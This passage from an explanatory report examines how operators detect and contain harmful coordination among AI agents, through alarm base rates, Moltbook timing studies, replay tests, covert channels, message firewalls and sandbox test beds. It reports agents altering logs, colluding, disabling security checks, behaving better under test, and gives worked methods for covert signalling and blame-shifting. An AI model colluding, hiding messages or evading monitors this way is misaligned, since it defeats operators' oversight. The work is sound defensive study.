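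### What each kind of evidence offers

The figures below come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best overall.

| Evidence | Access needed | Best reported result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a service | Records of requests and responses | All 80 known attacks detected with no false alarms, but at most 21.5% of new attacks | Groups whose requests look like honest use |
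| System logs | Linked application, network and system records | Alarms during the OpenAI and AISI incidents, though none identified a group | The purpose of permitted actions |
| Messages | Every channel and shared resource, and the text if the detector reads it | 25% of committee attempts caught before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Private channels, hidden messages and collusion without messages |
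| Outcomes | The results, and a list of what each task requires | AUROC of 0.99 after committee votes | Harm that has not happened yet, and attempts that fail |
| Activations | The internal state of every agent's model | 86% of committee attempts caught before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Collusion that nobody instructed |

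## How far can an alarm be trusted?

Even a detector that does well in tests would raise mostly false alarms, because honest groups far outnumber compromised ones. An alarm is still a reason to investigate. The operator then has to rule out innocent explanations, find out what caused the behaviour and decide which agents were responsible.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the invented software company runs 10,000 group sessions a day and one of them is compromised. The *base rate*, how often the thing a detector looks for occurs before any alarm, is then one in 10,000. The company's detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

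0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.9%

For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

P(compromised | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Detecting every attack would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1%. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 honest sessions. At that rate, a third of the alarms would be correct even if the detector missed half of all attacks.

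| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right, with one compromised session a day | Alarms that are right, with one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | 24% |

The last column matters because an operator rarely knows its base rate in advance.

Test results can hide the problem, because researchers include many attacks so that they have something to measure. In the tests by Tavakkoli and colleagues, 280 of the 440 runs were attacks. The detector that keeps a running total comparing traffic with known attacks was correct in 98% of its alarms. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

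It is also hard to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in N honest runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence. Tavakkoli and colleagues set their thresholds with 299 honest runs, far too few to establish a rate of 0.01%, which would take about 30,000. The company runs that many sessions every three days, but about three of them would be compromised. If those three had the highest scores and the company set its threshold just above them, the detector would miss those attacks. The company would also have to reset the threshold whenever the agents' work changed.

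A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and err independently, both flag only 0.01% of honest sessions. But if the second also flags half of the honest sessions that the first flags, both flag 0.5% of honest sessions, and fewer than 2% of double alarms are correct.

### Innocent reasons to act alike

Honest sessions can set off false alarms in several detectors at once because agents often behave alike without coordinating. They may run on the same model, follow the same instructions, have the same task or react to the same outside event.

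A false alarm rate calculated by assuming that agents act independently can be too low if one event affects many of them. If the company's agents acted independently, eight of them would open a new folder within an hour, and so set off the detector, about once in a thousand hours. But suppose that in one hour in a hundred, an outage sends agents looking for fixes and raises each one's chance of opening the folder from 1% to 10%. At least eight will then almost certainly open it, so the detector will raise about ten times as many false alarms as calculated.

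Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how strongly shared instructions can shape a large population. Its agents regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. About 63% were in "general", one of 5,400 communities on the site. Every example post in the site's instructions used that community.

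Zerhoudi and colleagues also used archived copies to identify six changes to the instructions, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to four. When a new checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", posts per day fell by 48%. A detector that looked for agents changing their behaviour in step would have flagged both shifts. The agents' tone and vocabulary stayed similar through all six changes, so the researchers attribute that similarity to the models.

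*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for Moltbook agents that secretly shared an operator. It used four signs: identical text, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and agents commenting on their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign. The closest pair in timing were both active in 61 of 64 periods. That much overlap can arise by chance, because two unconnected agents that post exactly every 30 minutes have a one-in-three chance of always posting in the same ten-minute periods. The 3,734 agents are therefore better treated as a list to investigate than as an estimate of how many were coordinating.

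### Human steering on Moltbook

If agents do act together, a person may be directing them. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated whether people were behind this behaviour by analysing the timing of posts.

The software that runs Moltbook's agents wakes each one on a schedule to check the site, at first every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular times, while a person who prompted it would break the rhythm. The measure is the *coefficient of variation*:

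CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 3.5 and 4.5 hours scores about 0.1. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores well over 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Li excluded comments because a mention by another agent can prompt a reply at any time.

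The data covered 55,932 agents, but 82% of them had posted too little to classify. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans, and left 29.9% unclassified.

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the site and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence because Li could place only four of the six originators on the timing scale, and so few agents count as autonomous that four chosen at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time.

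The main check on the method came from an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it came back on 3 February, every agent needed new login details. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that the agents people were steering came back first. But elsewhere Li attributes a jump in the share of autonomous agents after the restart to those agents coming back first. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Since a person had to log every agent in again, an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention.

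Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on. The timing classes also were not significantly associated with promotional content or with the characteristics of the agents' owners. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture separate aspects of human involvement. It could equally mean that timing doesn't measure human involvement very well.

Critics have focused on the assumption that irregular timing points to a person. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that nobody is likely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an automated agent can also have irregular timing if it answers a mention, retries a failed request or runs on a laptop that somebody switches off. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, though these were plainly automated. One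 had taken 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. Their figures seem to include comments, so they don't directly contradict Li's.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also raise a more direct objection. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's study, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for 80 hours, then every half-hour for 50 hours, would have a CoV of 1.2. Li's method would classify it as influenced by humans, even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

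Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts on a regular schedule may still be spreading the message its owner wrote. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure but treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior", and timing alone can't show much more than that.

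*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) instead concluded that posting on Moltbook was mostly automated. It flagged agents as possibly human-controlled if they met three of four conditions, such as rarely posting overnight or going silent for more than 12 hours. However, it defined night as midnight to 8 a.m. on the American east coast, which is afternoon and evening in Singapore. Both studies can be right, because a program can automatically post what a person told it to write.

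Li has stronger evidence of coordination than of human steering. Four accounts wrote 32% of Li's main comment sample, nearly all of it on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. That is plausible, but the accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which Li admits counts against it.

### Tests of cause

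Accidental experiments like Moltbook's are hard to interpret because several things often change together. On 25 February, the site started requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible, and it also relaxed its rules on following other agents. Posts rose by 160% and the share marked as spam nearly doubled, but the totals don't show how much each change contributed. An operator can run cleaner tests by changing one thing at a time.

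To test whether messages are spreading a behaviour, the company can hide them from some agents and compare those agents with the rest. Suppose 60 of its 200 agents have adopted the suspicious package. The company picks 70 of the other 140 at random and hides every note about the package from them. If two of those 70 adopt it in the next hour, compared with 20 of the 70 that can still see the notes, the notes were probably spreading it. If the numbers are about equal, the agents are probably finding the package for themselves.

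One drawback is that the package keeps spreading among half of the remaining agents during the test, while the other half may miss a useful repair. Agents can also find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did after OpenAI wiped its package store. And the test can miss a small effect. If 20 agents with the notes and 15 without them adopted the package, the difference could easily be due to chance. The test would need almost 600 agents in each half to detect an effect of that size reliably.

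A company can use replays to examine a single decision, such as an agent switching off a security check. It restores the agent to its state just before the decision, then runs it again both with and without its peers' messages. Models choose partly at random, so each version has to be run many times. If the agent switches off the check in 18 of 20 replays with the messages and 2 of 20 without them, the messages caused the difference. At OpenAI, replays could have shown whether the agent that waited for a peer to post GO would have attacked without that message. The outside investigators couldn't replay most of the agents because they couldn't run the research model.

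Forty replays of a one-hour session take 40 hours of agent time, and they are possible only if the company has saved the agent's memory, its files and the exact model version. The company also has to imitate any outside service the agent used, since it can't rewind the real one. An agent that notices the imitation may behave better than it did originally. Removing one message at a time can mislead, because if two peers gave the same advice, the agent may still act on one message when the other is removed. Testing every combination would avoid this, but ten messages have 1,024 combinations.

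The company can also replace one agent with a different model that has the same role, instructions and history. If the behaviour stops, the original model's tendencies probably contributed to it. If it continues, the cause is more likely the instructions, the task or the other agents. But the behaviour could also stop because the replacement is worse at the job, or because it writes in a way that changes how the other agents respond. And models from different companies share many tendencies, so a behaviour that continues after the swap could still come from the models. The company has to check first that the replacement can do the job, and repeat the swap enough times to rule out chance.

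### Who gets the blame

When several agents contributed to a harm, the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides the responsibility by giving each agent its average marginal contribution. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time. Record how much the harm increases when each one joins, then average over every possible order:

Shapley value of agent i = average over all orders of (harm just after i joins − harm just before)

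In the earlier example, agent A reads customer data and agent B posts in public. A leak becomes possible when the second of them joins. Each agent joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a value of ½. If agent C, which can also post, is added, there are six possible orders. A's arrival makes the leak possible in four of them, and B's and C's in one each, so A has a value of 2/3 and B and C have 1/6 each.

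C gets a sixth of the blame even if it did nothing that day. A gets most of it, though it may only have saved a summary as its job required. So the Shapley value measures how much the harm depended on each agent's presence, which helps in deciding whose access to restrict, but it does not show which agents did wrong.

An exact calculation requires knowing how much harm every possible subgroup causes. Ten agents form 1,024 subgroups, and the company would have to run most of them several times. Investigators can use a random sample of the orders instead, but 1,000 orders of 200 agents could still require up to 200,000 runs.

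A less demanding method is to have a language model read the logs and name the agent at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using failures from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step where the mistake occurred. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

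Dishonest agents undermine both methods. Shapley values assume that an agent behaves in the test runs as it did originally, but an agent that recognises a test can behave well, which lowers its share of the blame. An attacker can also shift blame onto A by adding copies of the agent that posts. If nine agents can post instead of one, A's value rises from 1/2 to 9/10, and the nine posters share the remaining 1/10.

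Log readers depend on an honest record. A dishonest agent can persuade an honest one to take the final harmful step, so that the honest agent appears to have made the mistake. It can also alter the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did, or write a flattering explanation that the model reading the log accepts. OpenAI's investigators had this last problem with their own analyst model. Storing logs where agents can't change them prevents alteration, but agents can still write false messages that end up in the logs.

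### When coordination looks like normal traffic

No detector can recognise coordination that looks exactly like honest work. Perfect imitation limits what a group can do, but the group may lose little by it. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 records, a group of 100 that behaved exactly like unconnected visitors would see about 259 records instead of 300.

The defender can then reduce what ordinary-looking requests reveal. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, permissions limited to a client's task, extra checks on some requests, shorter responses and a cap on how much the service reveals in total. For instance, the service could ask new visitors to explain their purpose once they had seen 200 different records between them. This would slow the group down even if nobody recognised it, but would also inconvenience honest visitors.

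Alarms still help detect coordination that leaves some trace. In the company's case, a session that sets off the alarm is about 94 times as likely to be compromised as one picked at random. The company's response to an alarm should depend on the cost of being wrong. If a compromised session would cause $100,000 of damage and a pause would prevent it, pausing every flagged session is worthwhile as long as each false alarm costs less than about $950. A short delay and a saved copy of the agents' state might easily cost less than that, but deleting a week of 200 agents' work would probably cost more. The saved copy would also make a replay possible.

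The company can also inspect some sessions at random, regardless of their scores. Inspecting 100 of the 10,000 sessions each day would find a compromised session only about once in 100 days, and only if the inspectors used evidence that the detector lacked, such as a close reading of the code. But the inspectors could find groups that never set off an alarm, and over time the company could estimate the base rate.

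## Can a sandbox block harmful coordination and keep the useful kind?

A sandbox can block harmful coordination and keep the useful kind only when the operator knows in advance what the agents need to tell each other. The sandbox can then allow those messages and block most others. At the invented software company, useful teamwork often depends on discoveries that nobody expected, and any channel that lets agents share those also lets them share harmful ones. Blocking all communication is barely practical, because almost anything that two agents share can carry a message.

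### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose someone runs another person's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking messages and written files isn't enough. If only one program at a time can use a certain file, the confined program can open and close it in a pattern, and a second program can read the pattern by trying to open the same file. The confined program can also switch between heavy and light work, so that another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called a route like this a *covert channel* because it wasn't intended to carry information.

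The company's package store would allow the same trick even if no agent could write to it. One agent sends a 1 by flooding the store with requests for a minute, or a 0 by leaving it alone for a minute, and another agent reads each bit by timing the store's responses. At one bit a minute, sending a 40-character login of about 240 bits takes four hours. The two agents must have agreed on the code beforehand. Other traffic would cause errors, but repetition can correct them.

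Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call on any other program. Isolating a group of agents this way would prevent useful teamwork as well as harmful coordination. Suppose each of ten agents has a one-in-ten chance of finding a faster way to run the security check. If they work in isolation, on average one of them will have it. If they share a file store and always follow each other's notes, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it and all ten then have it, so on average 6.5 agents will have it.

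Isolation cuts the average number of agents that use the harmful shortcut, four lines of code that switch the check off, from 6.5 to one. The figures for the helpful shortcut are the same. The sandbox treats the two notes alike because it controls which files an agent can read and write, and the notes differ only in what the code does.

### Full isolation

Full isolation makes most sense for work that doesn't need teamwork. The agents in OpenAI's July test were supposed to work alone, so a separate package store for each sandbox would have required storage and upkeep but wouldn't have blocked any legitimate cooperation. The same is true when the company wants ten independent opinions on a bug. An operator can test for leaks by placing a marker in one sandbox and looking for it from another.

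Full isolation requires blocking the network and giving each agent its own copy of the code and packages, its own login, and ideally its own machine, since programs on a shared machine can signal each other through timing. This is expensive with 200 agents, so an operator might close only the fast timing channels and accept the slow ones.

Isolation also ends if the agents' work has to be combined. Once a company merges its agents' code, each agent can read the comments the others left in it. The company can strip the comments and review the merged code, but the remaining code can still carry messages. Isolation doesn't stop copies of one model from separately making the same harmful choice, and it prevents agents from warning each other, which was one of the better defences in some experiments.

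### Fixed message formats

A less drastic option is to let agents exchange only messages in a fixed format. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested this for a personal assistant that deals with another company's agent, for instance to book a trip.

The other agent can write anything, but the assistant never reads its message. First, a language model converts the message into named fields, such as the price per night and the star rating. Ordinary software then deletes every field or value that the format doesn't allow. Nobody can list all hotel names in advance, so the software replaces each name with a label. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the model converting the message, but the software still checks the model's output.

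A second filter limits what the assistant can reveal by making the user's personal data less specific before the assistant receives it. A home address, for example, becomes "the Paris area". The filter never receives the other agent's messages, so the other agent can't manipulate it into revealing more.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance tests. With GPT-5 as the assistant, attempts to extract private information succeeded about 85% of the time without the filters and 10% with them. The success rate of attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions fell from 60% to 3%. In the travel tests, the filters did little harm to the plans. During attempts to extract information, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42, while the share of required steps they covered fell from 96.6% to 95.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about four percentage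 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that ratings rose partly because the filters removed manipulation attempts that would have distracted the assistant, so the gain may not appear in conversations with honest agents.

Most of the manipulation that still succeeded was in insurance, where the other agent offered extra products that the user didn't need. Such an offer is a valid message, and so is a false price. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that the filter may make a fraudulent offer more convincing by removing the pushy language around it.

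These tests set an honest assistant against a hostile outsider. Two colluding agents can get round the format more easily, because they can give the permitted values a private meaning. A message with eight fields and four allowed values in each can carry 16 bits, so 15 such messages are enough for the 240-bit login. The formats in the experiment had 112 to 217 fields and could carry much more. Even the cents in a hotel price could carry more than six bits. The company can limit this by having software fill in fields from facts it can check, such as whether a test passed, but not fields that record an agent's judgement.

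The company's larger loss is unplanned teamwork. Suppose its coding agents may send only a task number, a status (claimed, finished or stuck) and a test result. They can still divide up the work and avoid duplication, but the agent that discovers the faster security check has no field for sharing it. If the company adds a field for code, the four harmful lines fit as well. A fixed format therefore preserves only the coordination its designers thought of, which by definition excludes useful emergent behaviour. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly expect their method to work best where most of the vocabulary can be listed, and they name code generation and open-ended collaboration as harder cases.

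The company could instead allow free text and have another model rewrite each message, in the hope of keeping the meaning and destroying any hidden signals. But software work often depends on exact names and code, so a paraphrase can easily break it. A faithful paraphrase also preserves information hidden in the meaning itself, such as which of two equally good suggestions an agent makes.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem how to control coordination at scale and keep collaboration efficient without assuming either that the agents are trustworthy or that the operator tightly controls their channels.

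### Limits on volume and reach

An operator can also cap how much agents write to each other, which works well against bulk theft. An agent limited to 10 kilobytes a day would need about 274 years to send out a one-gigabyte customer database. But 200 agents that each sent a different piece would need only 500 days, so the cap has to apply to the whole group.

A cap on message size works badly against small secrets. Ten kilobytes has room for 250 logins of 40 characters each. If the company cuts the cap to 100 characters a day, an agent can no longer explain the faster security check, but it can still send two logins or the words "skip the check". Tightening the cap stops most teamwork before it stops the smallest harmful messages. The operator also has to count everything that can hold a message. OpenAI's agents began by writing in folder names, which a limit on file size would not have covered.

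Limiting how many agents can read a note may be more useful than limiting its length. As in the earlier example, if one in ten readers copies a shortcut, a limit of eight readers per note keeps it to about five agents on average. The limit would hold back the faster security check as much as the harmful code, but it would give the company time to make a judgement that the sandbox can't. The company could review whatever has spread to a few agents and release it to all 200 if it is sound. A handful of agents could still do harm before the review, and reviewers would face several hundred fixes on a busy day.

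### Separation after an alarm

The company could leave the agents connected and separate them only when a detector raises an alarm. Honest teams would then work normally except after a false alarm, which would affect about 100 honest sessions a day at the 1% rate in the earlier example. If the company restores the shared store after a ten-minute check, those sessions lose about 17 hours in total each day. If the check takes a day, about 100 sessions would be out of action at any moment.

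The weakness is that the alarm may sound late. If a harmful shortcut spreads with a reproduction number of 1.5, the number of agents to reset grows by roughly half with every round of delay. A leaked login can't be recalled at all. Detection rates alone don't measure this delay, so Tavakkoli and colleagues also measure how much a group of attackers has learned by the time the alarm sounds. If the attack is never detected, they count everything the group learned by the end.

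Separation also stops future messages but doesn't undo the effects of past ones. Agents that have already agreed on a plan can carry it out without further contact, and they might agree beforehand on what to do if the channel closes. The company would have to pause the agents as well as the channel, or restore them from copies saved before the behaviour began. The behaviour may also return if the channel comes back unchanged, as it did after OpenAI wiped its package store.

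An operator must know which agent wrote what before it can separate only the agents involved. A shared login, like the one at OpenAI, makes this difficult. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a proposed system, BlockA2A, that gives each agent a verifiable identity, anchors its audit records in a blockchain and lets operators revoke an agent's access. The system would make it easier to target a response, but it would not help the operator decide whether a response was needed.

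### Making the agents more careful

All these measures restrict the channel. The alternative is to leave it open and change how agents respond to the messages they receive. Peigné and colleagues measured how much this reduces useful coordination in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and a robot operator. After the agents had started a harmless research task, the researchers sent one of the other five a message intended to make the group mix chemicals that would explode. The message had to spread through the group to reach the robot.

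The researchers compared four defences. Two added instructions to every agent, either to beware of suspicious messages or to work actively against their spread. The other two, which they call *vaccines*, put a false memory at the start of each agent's history. In one version, the agent had refused a malicious request on a different subject. In the other, it had also warned the other agents.

They ran each defence 180 times, divided equally among five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by giving single agents strange but harmless requests and counting how often the agents complied.

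| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The memory of warning others worked best, but its lead over the two instructions in preventing explosions is small enough to be chance. Its main advantage is that agents stayed as cooperative as before, whereas the instructions made them refuse many requests they should have accepted. With one version of GPT-4o, the instruction to actively resist prevented every explosion but cut acceptance from 92% to 17%. The memory of simply refusing also prevented every explosion with that model, without changing acceptance.

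An operator who measured only explosions would have rated the instructions almost as highly as the best vaccine. Operators can detect the harm a defence does to ordinary work, sometimes called a *multi-agent security tax*, only if they measure that work too. The effect of a defence also depends on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the memory of refusing made no difference, and half the runs still ended in an explosion. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both instructions and the memory of warning others seemed to make explosions slightly more likely, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

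The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks were simple by current standards. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a stand-in for working well together, and they didn't measure whether the laboratory completed its research. The vaccines also protect agents that are trying to do their jobs from messages that don't belong there. In July, many of OpenAI's agents were looking for a way round their tasks and welcomed the messages, so a memory of refusing strangers might not have deterred them.

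### Who can talk to whom

An operator who can't close every channel may still choose how to arrange them. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found that giving agents fewer connections, or less information about each other, often doesn't make them safer.

The researchers gave harmful and ordinary tasks to single agents and to groups in 13 arrangements overall. The groups worked in a web browser, on a desktop computer or on code. In a *star*, a coordinator gives each specialist its instructions and the specialists can't contact each other. In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. In a *mesh*, all the agents can talk to each other and none is in charge. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with four specialists.

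| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

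In browser tasks, the star was the most dangerous arrangement, even though it kept the specialists apart. The coordinator broke a harmful task into single clicks and form entries, and a specialist that sees only "fill in this field" has no reason to refuse. In the mesh, every agent could see the whole goal, and the groups refused far more often, but they also completed the fewest ordinary tasks. In coding tasks, the chain was the most dangerous. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and then tested the program, so a harmful request probably looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the agent that wrote the code.

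Giving agents a shared memory had no consistent effect either. In the browser mesh, it raised the completion of ordinary tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%, while completion of harmful tasks rose only from 7% to 8%. This is the study's best example of more communication helping useful work with almost no loss of security. In the coding star, groups with shared memory completed more harmful tasks (23.8%) and fewer ordinary ones (38%), though both changes could be chance. The desktop figures are weaker still, because they come from 44 harmful tasks. Almost no group could do the ordinary desktop tasks at all, so these tests can't show how much a safer arrangement would reduce useful work there.

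Using a newer model affected the results more than any arrangement of agents did. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks, however the researchers divided the work, and at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks. Dividing the work had a large effect on weaker models. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks as a single agent and 40% when two specialists shared them.

Hagag and colleagues studied a malicious user who asks for something harmful. They did not study agents that collude or instructions planted by an outsider, and they did not test monitors. A mesh that helps agents recognise a bad request might also help them spread a bad idea. The narrower lesson for sandboxes is that a barrier between agents can hide a task's purpose from agents that would otherwise have refused it. An operator who separates agents should therefore give at least one of them, or a person, a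 view of the whole task and the power to stop it.

### Economies with adjustable barriers

A company can rearrange its own agents, but agents from different owners will also trade and negotiate with each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, extend the idea of a sandbox to whole markets of agents. They classify these markets by whether somebody designed them or they arose by themselves, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily what happens inside affects the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without deliberate design.

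*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, argues that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills rather than in a single model, so safety work has to cover the group. As a safety measure, it proposes closed or partly closed economies in which market rules govern how the agents deal with each other, with audits, reputations and oversight.

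At the invented company, agents might bid for computing time with tokens that they can't exchange for money. If they bid the price absurdly high, the damage stays inside the sandbox. If the market works well for a month, the company could let agents spend a little real money. Adjusting the barrier in steps like this is more practical than choosing once between open and closed.

But the barrier protects outsiders more than it prevents collusion. In Anthropic's experiment, sellers with no direct channel matched each other's prices by watching a public list. A price is a shared resource like any other, and a market cannot work without prices. Reputations can also fail if copies of a model give each other good reviews, so whoever runs the market needs to know which agents have the same owner or the same model. And if the economy is only partly closed, somebody must decide which goods, payments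 and messages may cross the barrier. That decision raises the same problems as a fixed message format.

Owners also have a reason to open the sandbox early, because agents that can trade with the outside world are worth more to them. The proposals need someone with authority over all the owners to resist this, but a company has that authority only over its own agents. At OpenAI, the barrier was meant to be closed, and the company didn't know it was open. A control for adjusting permeability is useful only if the operator can measure how permeable the barrier already is.

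### The sandbox as a test bed

A sandbox can also help operators find harmful coordination before they deploy a group of agents. To do this, it must give the agents room to coordinate and only has to protect everyone outside it. RiskLab, a toolkit by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), supports controlled tests of this kind. According to Tavakkoli and colleagues, it covers risks such as collusion and agents taking more resources than they should.

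It is easy to miss collusion when a simulation is run only a few times. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers ran a simulated market five times with each of three sets of instructions. Collusion appeared in one run with basic instructions, in none when agents also had guidance on strategy, and in three when agents had a persona that valued long-term gains. The researchers suspect that the persona made collusion more likely, but with only five runs per set, these differences could be due to chance.

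Seeing no collusion in five runs is not reassuring either. If agents collude in 20% of runs, five runs will show no collusion about a third of the time, and zero in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 20% of runs, and 299 runs for one that occurs in 1%.

Running many small tests doesn't make up for the size of a real group, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose any two agents have a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting an unsanctioned exchange on a given day. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a one-day test has about a 0.2% chance of showing an exchange. Twenty separate groups of ten contain 200 agents but only 900 pairs, which raises the chance to 4%. If the same 200 agents can all reach each other, they form 19,900 pairs, and the chance is 63%.

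Short tests have the same weakness. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board ran for about seven hours before posting its first request, so a six-hour test would have ended before that request. Agents also need time to exhaust the legitimate options, learn what others do, and form a habit of returning favours. Tavakkoli and colleagues cite *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) as evidence that undesirable coordination can emerge from repeated interaction.

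Test groups also tend to be simpler than real ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that its own collusion tests may not capture changing proportions of different agents, cooperation across platforms, or the logins and delays that agents meet in real systems. Leaving out logins and delays may overstate the danger, since they would often slow a group down, but testing on only one platform may understate it. The same report found that more capable models posed a greater risk of collusion, so an operator can't rely on earlier test results after changing the model.

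Realistic tests are usually connected to real systems, which is how AISI's agents came to leave material on the public internet. Building imitations inside the sandbox is safer. The company could set up a package store that looks like the real one, let agents write to it, and record every file, folder name and request. To see how readily an agent would join a group, the company could plant notes from invented agents, some with useful fixes and some with the four lines that switch off the check. The share of agents that follow each kind of note would roughly indicate the benefit and the danger of opening a channel. Agents that recognise an imitation may behave better than usual, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

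The company could then connect its agents in stages, from 10 to 50 to 200, and watch each stage for at least as long as the agents' longest tasks. The number of pairs of agents would rise from 45 to 1,225 and then to 19,900. The last step would still add more than 18,000 untested pairs, so the company would need to keep a way to disconnect the agents.
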